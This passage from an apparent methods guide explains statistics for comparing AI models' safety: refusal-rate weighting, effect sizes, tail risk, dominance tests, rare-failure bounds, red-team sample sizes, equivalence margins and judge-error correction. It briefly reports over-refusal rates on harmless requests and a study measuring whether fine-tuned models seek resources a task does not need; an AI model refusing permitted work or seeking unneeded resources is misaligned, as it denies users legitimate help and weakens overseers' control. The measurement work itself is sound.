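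Even with a complete list of models, a researcher must choose how to weight them. Weidener and colleagues report average refusal rates on harmless requests of 22.2% for 11 American models and 16.8% for six Asian ones. But four of the American models are Anthropic's. When each company's models are averaged first, the order reverses, with 13.4% for the American companies and 20.1% for the Asian ones. A researcher can average over models to describe the list or over companies to describe a typical company, but describing what users encounter would require weighting each model by how much people use it.

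## How should significance be read when thousands of responses are compared?

In a large study almost every comparison is significant, so readers learn little from significance alone. *SHARP*, the study of social harms with 55 pairs of models, is a good example, and it includes enough figures to check some of its results. The researchers gave eleven models the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and kept one response per model to each prompt, 9,911 in all.

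Three judge models rated every response for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers turned the ratings into a number h between 0 and 1 for each of these four harms, using a formula that leans towards the harshest judge. They then combined the four numbers into one risk score:

L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

A response with h = 0.5 for one harm and 0 for the rest scores 0.69. Raising that h to 0.9 increases the score to 2.30. A response with h = 0.5 for all four harms scores 2.77. The researchers use the score to compare models, not to estimate how much harm occurs in the real world.

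### A minute p-value and a modest effect

The Friedman test on these scores gave χ² = 1,629.91 with 10 degrees of freedom. The p-value is about 10⁻³⁴⁴, too small for ordinary software to store, so the paper reports it as approximately zero. After Holm's correction, 48 of the 55 pairs differed significantly. But Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.18.

These results are compatible because χ² equals W multiplied by the number of prompts and by one less than the number of models. If W stays the same, adding enough prompts makes the p-value arbitrarily small.

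| Prompts | χ² for eleven models when W is 0.18 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 181 | about 10⁻³³ |
| 901 | 1,630 | about 10⁻³⁴⁴ |

The p-value means that if every order of the models were equally likely on each prompt, average ranks this far apart would almost never occur. A W of 0.18 means that the models' rankings on two randomly chosen prompts have an average correlation of about 0.18. Knowing which models did badly on one prompt therefore does little to help predict which will do badly on the next.

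Ties explain a small part of the low W. The published average ranks give a χ² of 1,288 before the correction for ties, so ties must have been common. Prompts on which all the models tie lower W, but even if every tie came from such prompts, W on the remaining prompts would be only 0.23.

The variance table in *SHARP* is consistent with this. Differences between models account for 13.9% of the variance in scores, and differences between prompts account for 25.8%. The other 60.3% is the residual, which here combines changes in the models' ranking from prompt to prompt with random variation in answers and ratings.

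The choice of model can matter even when it explains only a modest share of the variance. Llama 3.1 405B had a mean score of 2.15 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.16. That gap of 2.0 is larger than the standard deviation of all the scores, which is about 1.7 based on the published figures. The models' share of the variance is low because several of the other models have similar means and individual responses vary widely.

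By the same figures, a difference of only about 0.13 between two models' means is enough to be significant before correction. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association states that even a trivial effect will be significant with enough data or precise enough measurements, while a large one may not be if the study is small. Whether a difference of 0.13 matters depends on what the score represents and what decision follows from it.

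### Checking the variance between prompts

*SHARP* also reports a mixed model with a random effect for prompts, which estimated the prompt variance at about zero. That would mean no prompt is generally more dangerous than any other, which conflicts with the paper's other results. In the table, prompts account for 25.8% of the variance.

Chance alone would produce some of that 25.8%. The averages for 901 equally dangerous prompts would still differ a little, and would account for about 8% of the variance. An F ratio allows for this. The paper does not report one for prompts, but it can be recalculated from the published table:

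F = (0.2583/900) / (0.6027/9,000) = 4.3

With this many scores, chance alone would rarely push F outside the range 0.9 to 1.1. The prompts' share of the variance that remains after removing differences between models is

(F − 1)/(F − 1 + 11) = 3.3/14.3 = 0.23

With a complete table like this one, a standard mixed model should give practically the same share. A separate fixed effect for each prompt and a random effect for prompts both describe a shift in every model's score on a given prompt. The researchers suggest that the fixed effects capture the differences better, but that cannot reconcile a variance of zero with an F of 4.3.

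A failed fit could explain the zero estimate, because the software searches for the best variance estimate step by step and can stop at zero by mistake. Alternatively, the fit may have worked and someone misread the output. The paper reports an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.187 for the mixed model, but R² would be about 0.14 if the prompt variance were truly zero. The models' share comes to 0.187 when the calculation leaves out the variance between prompts, as would happen if the software had estimated that variance but the summary had omitted it. Only the original output could show which happened.

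The Friedman test and the pairwise tests do not use the mixed model, so the error does not affect them. But someone planning a similar study could wrongly conclude from a prompt variance of zero that all 9,911 responses were independent. With a correlation of 0.23 between scores on the same prompt, the design effect for eleven models is 3.3, so the responses estimate the models' overall average on prompts of this kind about as precisely as 3,000 independent responses would.

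### Tail risk

An average can hide a few very bad responses. *SHARP* therefore uses tail risk, a model's mean score on the worst 5% of prompts, as its main measure. This is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term borrowed from finance.

The invented table has too few scores for a worst 5%, so this example uses the worst third, which is calculated the same way. The two worst scores average 6.5 for model A, 7.5 for B and 9 for C. These scores come from prompts 5 and 6 for A and C, but from prompts 4 and 6 for B. Because each model's worst scores can come from different prompts, researchers cannot compare these tails by subtracting scores prompt by prompt.

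In *SHARP*, tail scores ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude's risk was lower overall, but the worst 5% of prompts contributed more than half of its total score, compared with a fifth of Llama's.

To compare tails, the researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 901 prompts at random from the original 901, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
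2. Using the same draw for every model, find each model's worst 5% and average those scores.
3. Subtract one model's tail score from the other's.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Two models are separable if the range excludes zero. This was true of 44 of the 55 pairs, compared with 48 in the signed-rank tests. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the 48 were significant after Holm's correction, while the paper describes no correction for the tail comparisons. Such a correction could lower the count of 44 but not raise it.

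Resampling whole prompts keeps the models' scores on each prompt paired, but pairing reduces the variance of differences in tail scores much less than it does for differences in means. The paper's intervals for six close pairs of models imply that pairing removed at most about a fifth of that variance. A likely reason is that models often have different worst prompts.

The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45, so tail scores are also less precise than means. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval runs from 2.00 to 2.31 for the mean (about 7% either side) and from 6.9 to 10.2 for the tail score (about 20% either side). Even so, the order of the models is fairly stable. When the researchers changed the tail to the worst 10% or the worst 2.5%, only one pair of models changed places each time.

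A bootstrap cannot reveal a kind of failure that none of the 901 prompts provoked. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that testing on a fixed distribution of prompts preserves how common each behaviour is but gives little detail about rare ones. Tail risk can also refer to rare harmful answers among many answers to the same prompt, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies. *SHARP* cannot measure this kind of tail risk because it has only one answer per prompt.

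### Ranks, means and tails answer different questions

A model's average rank shows whether it tends to do worse than the others on the same prompt, regardless of how much worse. Its mean score reflects the total risk over many prompts, and its tail score shows how bad its worst responses are.

| Model | Average rank | Mean score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.13 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
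| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.99 | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.15 | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Mistral Large | 6.43 | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.62 | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.27 | 2.15 | 8.40 |

Mistral Large has a better average rank than DeepSeek-Chat but a slightly worse mean and tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly better mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse rank and tail. These gaps are small, and the data do not establish that the order of either pair depends on the measure used. For example, the interval for the difference in tail scores between DeepSeek and Mistral runs from −1.18 to 0.71, which includes zero.

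The evidence that tail scores show differences between models that means miss is weaker than the paper suggests. Its example of a "decision flip" compares GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek-Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. According to the abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in the published table, any two models whose means are within 10% of each other have tail scores within about 13%.

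Means and tail scores also depend on the scale. The logarithm in the risk score stretches the top of the original 0-to-1 scale without changing the order of responses. Mistral's mean is lower than DeepSeek's on the original scale (0.413 against 0.434) but higher on the stretched one. Neither scale is more correct, since the researchers say that only the order of the scores is meaningful.

The most extreme scores also depend on a small constant. If h is exactly 1 for any harm, the logarithm is infinite, so the researchers add one millionth before taking it, which limits each harm's contribution to 13.8. Adding one thousandth would have limited it to 6.9, and this difference could noticeably change a tail score if even a few of 45 responses reached the limit. The published robustness checks vary the formula for combining judges and the size of the tail, but not this constant.

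### Comparing whole distributions

Researchers can use stochastic dominance, an idea from economics, to compare the full distributions of two models' scores instead of a single summary of each. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) developed tests of this kind in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. In their work, higher scores mean better responses, so the definitions below are reversed for risk scores, where higher is worse.

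Under first-order dominance, one model is safer than another if, at every level of severity, the share of its responses that are at least that severe is no larger than the other model's. Anyone who prefers less harm would choose it. Second-order dominance is less demanding. It requires that the average severity of the safer model's worst 1% of responses be no higher than the other model's, and likewise for the worst 2% and so on up to 100%. These averages include tail risk, at the small percentages, and the overall mean, at 100%.

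Models B and C in the invented table show the difference. The running totals add up each model's scores from the worst down.

| Model | Scores, worst first | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| B | 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 2 | 8, 15, 20, 24, 28, 30 |
| C | 10, 8, 6, 6, 3, 3 | 10, 18, 24, 30, 33, 36 |

B does not have first-order dominance over C, because B's fifth-worst score is 4 and C's is 3. But B's running totals are all lower, so it has second-order dominance. Anyone who thinks each extra point of severity matters at least as much as the one before would prefer B, and that is a reasonable attitude to serious harm.

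Second-order dominance also corrects the misleading signed-rank result described earlier, which favoured a model that scored 1 on 85 prompts and 10 on the other 15 over one that always scored 2. The model that always scored 2 has second-order dominance because its worst responses average 2, however many are included, while the other model's average at least 2.35.

In some pairs, neither model dominates. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher tail score, so neither has second-order dominance over the other in the observed data. Choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give the tail.

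B's dominance over C describes six prompts, and extending it to other prompts requires a test. A single crossing between the two distributions breaks exact dominance, so Nitsure and colleagues allow small violations. They square the gaps between the distributions and calculate the share of the total that comes from gaps going the wrong way. For first-order dominance of B over C, the gaps between scores in the same position are 2, 1, 1, 2, −1 and 1. The squares add up to 12, and the negative gap contributes 1, so the share is 1/12, or 0.08. A share of 0 means perfect dominance by B, and 1 means perfect dominance by C.

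The null hypothesis is that this share is above a chosen limit, so the claim that a model is safer needs evidence. A significant result indicates which model is safer across the whole distribution, which the Friedman test does not.

Nitsure and colleagues also offer a version that needs no limit. It averages each model's violation shares against all the other models and compares the averages. Like average ranks, this version has the weakness that adding a third model can change how two others compare.

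They tested five open models on about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, with ten completions per prompt. MosaicML's MPT 30B was the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most under every order of dominance they used. In a separate comparison of how well twelve models follow instructions, Flan-T5 ranked near the bottom by dominance but sixth by average win rate against other models, a measure that ignores how badly a model loses.

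The published algorithm resamples each model's scores separately, although the models answered the same prompts. An appendix gives a variance formula that accounts for the dependence between such scores. Resampling whole prompts, with every model's completions included, would be a simple fix.

In later work, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) test for dominance on several measures jointly in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. *SHARP* combines four harms into one score, which joint testing could avoid. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses first-order dominance during safety training to push a model's whole distribution of harm below that of a reference model.

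Some other methods for comparing distributions don't show the direction of a change. For example, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) measures the distance between two sets of responses. A large distance shows that behaviour changed a lot, but not whether it became safer or more dangerous.

### What to report beside a p-value

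The most useful addition to a significance test is the size of the difference in the original units, with a confidence interval. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends confidence intervals and advises researchers to choose the number of cases in advance so that the study can detect a difference large enough to matter.

Suppose a developer would delay a release only if the rate of harmful responses rose by at least 2 percentage points. In a test with 20,000 prompts, the rate rises by 0.3 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5. This rise is statistically significant but too small to affect the decision. In a test with 200 prompts, the rate rises by 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11. This rise is not statistically significant, but the true rise could easily be large enough to justify a delay.

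The figures in *SHARP* show what else helps readers interpret a comparison of many responses.

| What to report | Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *SHARP* |
|---|---|
| Mean scores with intervals | 2.15 (2.00 to 2.31) and 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) |
| Number of independent prompts and answers to each | 901 prompts, one answer each |
| Consistency of the models' order across prompts | W = 0.18 for all eleven models |
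| Tail scores with intervals | 8.4 (6.9 to 10.2) and 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |
| Number of prompts in each tail | About 45 |
| Number of comparisons and any correction | 55 signed-rank tests with Holm's correction; 55 tail comparisons with none described |

For a claim about two named models, readers also need the interval for the difference between them, the share of prompts on which each model did worse, and the share on which they tied. Wasserstein and Lazar also ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran and how they chose which results to report.

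Scores on an unfamiliar scale also need examples. Readers cannot tell from the numbers alone how much worse a response scoring 8 is than one scoring 2, but a few sample responses at each level would make the difference clear.

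## What can be concluded from rare failures or from no significant difference?

When a small study finds no harmful responses from a model, or no significant difference between two models, readers can mistake this for evidence of safety. How reassuring the result is depends on how high a failure rate, or how large a difference, the study could have missed.

### Intervals when failures are rare

The usual 95% interval for a failure rate relies on a normal approximation. For an observed rate p̂ on N independent prompts, it is

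p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

If no response is harmful, p̂ is 0 and the 95% normal-approximation interval has no width, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling a set with no failures always produces another set with no failures. With one failure in 20 prompts, the normal-approximation interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

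Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

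Three other methods work better with few prompts:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, calculating the standard error from p instead of p̂. It therefore has some width even when there are no failures.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%.
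- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + failures, 1 + harmless responses), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

| Method | No failures in 20 | One failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
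| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single model, because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. However, their main simulation draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian prior assumes, which favours the Bayesian interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, instead used fixed rates from 2% to 98%. The Bayesian interval contained the true rate 94.9% of the time on average but only 81% in the worst case. The worst case was 91% for Wilson, 95% for Clopper-Pearson and 17% for the normal interval. Clopper-Pearson's extra width may be worth accepting when the claim is that a dangerous failure is rare.

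Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian method for the difference between two models on the same prompts. Arawjo found that a simpler method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage. It adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction and calculates the ordinary paired interval. In the earlier table, where only B was harmful on 15 of 100 prompts and only A on 5, this gives an interval of 1.0 to 18.6 percentage points. If the models had agreed on all 100 prompts, the ordinary interval would have no width, while Bonett and Price's would run from −2.7 to 2.7 points.

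### No failures in 300 prompts

If a model's failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 prompts the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

The upper bound on the failure rate assumes independent prompts. If the 300 prompts came from 30 templates and all versions of a template gave the same result, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent prompts, and the bound would be 9.5%. A test with no failures can't show how strongly results within a template are related, so this has to be estimated from earlier data.

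Repeating prompts has a similar limit. If a model gives ten harmless answers to each of 300 prompts, the upper bound on its average failure rate for those prompts is about 0.1%. Without further assumptions, the bound for new prompts is still about 1%, because the model might always fail on a small share of prompts that the sample missed.

Comparing two models that both rarely fail is harder still. Suppose each answers its own set of 300 prompts, and one has no failures while the other has five. Given five failures in total, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that all of them would fall in the same set by chance. This two-sided p-value is 0.06. If the second model had six failures instead, it would be 0.03. As with McNemar's exact test on shared prompts, adding prompts would not help if they produced no more failures.

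The result with five failures is not significant, but that does not show that the models are equally safe. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the second model's failure rate extends to nearly 4%.

### What a red-team evaluation can prove

In a red-team evaluation, people or software try to make a model produce harmful responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about a model in use. The test needs enough prompts to distinguish a real effect from chance, the prompts need to represent those the model will receive, and the model has to remain safe when the same requests are worded differently.

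The paper's formulas address the first condition. Suppose a model fails at either a risky rate p or an acceptable rate q. A test with no failures multiplies the odds that the model is risky by [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]ⁿ. Reducing those odds by a factor of F therefore takes about

n = ln(F)/(p − q)

prompts. With 520 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate about fourteenfold. For 0.1% against 0.05%, it cuts them by only 23%.

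The table gives the number of prompts needed when the acceptable rate is half the risky one.

| Standard for a test with no failures | Risky rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risky model has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of the risky rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The factor F depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely before testing, F should be 100.

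The same paper applies these formulas to eight test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to meet the first standard for a 1% failure rate, but none has enough for 0.1%. Comparing models takes more prompts. The suites' chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%, and an 80% chance would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and separate prompt sets. These figures assume particular failure rates and independent prompts. Some of the suites also don't measure harmful responses, including one that uses harmless prompts to test whether models refuse too often.

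Meeting the first condition does not help if the second is not met. By one measure, prompts in two popular suites were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user requests. Those requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the suites represent requests from people trying to cause harm.

Developers also leave out information that readers need. In nine public documents about advanced models, the audit found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and no result with enough information to judge how the trials were related.

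Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials, but a tester who adapts each message to the last reply has run only one trial, however many messages it took. Suppose this procedure finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none in a given model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead finds a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the same result lowers the odds by only a third. Researchers therefore need to know how often the procedure finds failures in both kinds of model. They can estimate the rate for unsafe models by testing a model known to be unsafe.

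### Planning to detect a difference

The power of a test is its probability of finding a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power.

For yes-or-no scores on shared prompts, the standard error depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the prompts, detecting a difference of δ takes about

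n = 7.85 × d/δ²

independent prompts with one answer from each model. The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, before rounding.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new release fails at least 2 percentage points more often than the current one, and the two releases gave different results on 10% of prompts in a pilot. If both releases are tested on the same prompts, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.10/0.02² ≈ 1,960 prompts. With separate prompt sets and failure rates of 10% and 12%, the developer would need about 3,840 prompts for each release. If the shared prompts came in groups of five paraphrases and the differences between releases had a within-group correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8 and the developer would need about 3,530 shared prompts.

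Collecting more answers per prompt would reduce only the within-prompt part of the variance. Suppose that part is 40% of the total. Four answers per prompt would then lower the requirement from 1,960 prompts to about 1,370, but raise the number of answers needed from each release to about 5,500. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, about 1,180 prompts would still be needed. Collecting more answers is worthwhile when good prompts are hard to write and answers are easy to collect.

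Researchers can sometimes use other models' published results to plan a study instead of running a pilot. Qiu used ten earlier systems' results on software tasks to predict how much less precise a new system's score would be if its 40 tasks came from only a few projects. For a typical system, the predictions were within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects.

Detecting small changes in the rate of rare failures requires especially large samples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Yet some studies of such changes rely on repeated answers to only eight questions.

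### No significant difference is not evidence of equal safety

If the developer above had tested only 200 prompts, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points. A real increase of 2 points would then be significant only about 15% of the time. The other 85% of the time, the developer would report "no significant difference" even though the release was worse.

A common version of this mistake is to claim that a model compressed to run more cheaply performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such published claims, and none came with a limit, stated beforehand, on how large a difference would still count as equal performance.

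In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a Qwen model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, because each was right on many that the other got wrong. In a wider collection of public results, 145 comparisons had exactly equal scores, but in 128 of them the models got different items right. In a risk study, a new release could have the same failure rate as the old one while failing on different prompts, including some that the old one handled safely. Reporting how many prompts each release failed on that the other did not would reveal this.

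### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that two models are about equally safe, a researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. An equivalence test then reverses the usual burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the models differ by at least m, and the researcher has to reject it in both directions:

1. Test whether the difference is below m, at the one-sided 0.05 level.
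2. Test whether it is above −m, at the same level.

Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval.

If model B's failure rate is 1 percentage point higher than model A's and the margin is 3 points, the conclusion depends on the standard error.

| Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
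|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −2.3 to 4.3 | −2.9 to 4.9 | No | No |
| 1 point | −0.6 to 2.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 points | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row the study is simply inconclusive. In the last, B is slightly riskier, but by less than the margin.

A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new model is worse by less than the margin. It suits most safety decisions, since a much safer release is not a problem. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a one-sided 0.025 level for this test, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in risk has to be below the margin.

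In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used equivalence tests to study scaffolds, the software that organises how a model works through a task. Six models answered four sets of safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored responses. Two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant, but small enough to count as equivalent to no change under a 2-point margin set in advance. The third scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points. In a related experiment, changing the question format lowered scores on a factual control test by 1.0 point. This drop was not significant, but Gringras did not call the formats equivalent.

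These results apply to averages over models and question sets, so an equivalence result does not show that every model is unaffected. Under the third scaffold, one model's score fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8 on the same set of questions.

Equivalence tests also need a planned sample size. For two models that are truly equal, Singh uses the formula n = 6.18 × d/m² and calculates that the two compressed Qwen versions would need 2,730 problems for a 2-point margin. The multiplier 6.18 gives 80% power for a single one-sided test, but an equivalence test requires two one-sided tests to succeed, which would happen only about 60% of the time with 2,730 problems. For 80% power, the multiplier should be 8.56, which gives about 3,780 problems.

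In the developer's example, where the releases disagree on 10% of prompts, the developer needs 1,960 prompts to show non-inferiority within 2 points at the stricter 0.025 level if the releases are equally safe. If the new release is really 1 point worse, it is only 1 point from the margin, and the developer needs about 7,850 prompts.

### Who should set the margin?

A statistical test can't determine how much additional harm is acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises researchers to set the margin before seeing the data and to base it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. For risk, that means estimating how much harm the margin would permit. If the prompts represented a service's requests, an increase of 1 percentage point would mean 10,000 more harmful responses per million requests. That might be tolerable for mildly rude answers but not for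 dangerous advice to someone in crisis, so the margin needs to depend on the type of harm.

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a wide margin, so it is better to involve people who answer for the harm or understand it in choosing the margin, such as a regulator or, for crisis conversations, clinicians. They can also compare the consequences of an unsafe release with those of a delay. The developer can still estimate how many prompts each margin would require.

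The margin also has to suit the starting rate. With a 2-point margin, a model whose failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.4% stays within the limit although it fails almost five times as often. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. All 12 models tested for equivalence met that standard across the two languages, including four with significant differences of up to 4.8 points. Differences of that size may not matter for puzzles but could matter a great deal for harmful responses.

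Small increases in failure rate can also add up across releases. If each release fails 1.5 points more often than the one before, each can pass a test with a 2-point margin, yet after five releases the failure rate has risen by 7.5 points. Comparing every release with the same reference prevents this.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For a difference of 1 point with a standard error of 2, the smallest margin is 4.3 points. Readers can then compare it with their own limit. However, a researcher who calculates 4.3 and then declares 4.5 an acceptable margin has chosen the test to fit the result. Ordinary equivalence tests do not allow for margins that depend on the data, but *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods that do.

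### An instrument that reports what it could have missed

Kaplan reports such bounds in a study of whether further training changes a model's dispositions, including its willingness to seek resources a task does not need. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and compared them with copies trained only on correct advice. The test of self-interest had 30 questions with six paraphrases of each, and Kaplan resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals.

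To check the method, Kaplan also ran null tests, in which every version of a model answered all the questions twice. The true difference between two runs of the same model is zero, so a sound method should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. For self-interest, it found one in 2 of 40 cases. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points, so randomness alone can produce an apparent change of that size. Because both runs use the same questions, a null test does not check whether the results would hold for new ones.

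For each comparison that found no significant change, Kaplan gives an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the Qwen model gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often than the copy trained on correct advice. This difference was not significant, and its equivalence bound was 3 points either way. For some other comparisons, the study could not rule out a change of 5 points. Kaplan had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not formally set it as a margin, so the bounds describe what the data can exclude and are not tests against a preset margin.

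The 3-point bound also leaves out differences between the servers that ran the models, which shifted an unchanged model's score by up to about 3 points. It applies only to the setting tested, in which Qwen reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model's rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower than that of the copy trained on correct advice.

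## When does a significant difference come from the measurement?

Suppose models D and E each give a harmful response to 5% of prompts. A judge model catches 90% of the harmful responses from either one, but it also flags some safe responses by mistake: 2% of D's and 6% of E's, perhaps because E discusses the danger before refusing. The rate that the judge reports is

Flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

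This gives 6.4% for D and 10.2% for E. The table shows the result of a standard test of that gap when each model answers its own set of prompts. The z value is the gap divided by its standard error.

| Prompts per model | Standard error of the gap | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.2 points | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 1,500 | 1.0 point | 3.8 | 0.0002 |
| 15,000 | 0.3 points | 12 | about 10⁻³² |

The models are equally safe, so any significant difference between them here is false. A larger study makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, because adding prompts shrinks the random error but not the 3.8-point gap. The gap remains because the judge makes the same mistakes on every new batch.

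Pairing does not remove judge error that differs between models either, because it removes only effects the models share. In the invented table, C averages 2 points more than A, with a paired p-value of 0.003. If the judge had added 2 points to the score of every reply from C because C's replies are longer, the true averages would be equal and the p-value would still be 0.003. Judge error can also hide a real difference if the judge wrongly flags the safer model more often.

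### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label some of the responses that the judge scored, a researcher can estimate the judge's error rates and work back to the true rate:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This is (6.4 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 5% for D and (10.2 − 6)/(90 − 6) = 5% for E. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

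The error rates are also estimates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls for intervals that cover uncertainty from both the test responses and the labelled responses. Suppose each model answers 1,500 prompts and people check 200 safe responses from each. With only the uncertainty from the test responses, the 95% interval for the difference between D and E extends 2.3 points either side of zero. Adding the uncertainty in the false-alarm rates widens it to 4.9 points either side, even if the detection rate is known exactly. More than three-quarters of the variance then comes from the labels, so labelling more responses would help more than testing more prompts.

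Because labelling is expensive, a researcher might label only one model's responses and apply the same correction to both models. The false-alarm rate then cancels out of the comparison, and the correction divides the raw gap by J. This makes the gap larger and can't reverse it if it points the wrong way. Using D's error rates for both models would turn the false 3.8-point gap into 4.3 points.

This can go badly wrong with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

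| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Same formula, separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

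Corrected average = human average on labelled responses + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled responses)

The weight λ falls towards 0 if the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mainly on the human labels. In the biology test, this method got the direction of the difference right, but its interval did not contain the true difference. When J is this low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

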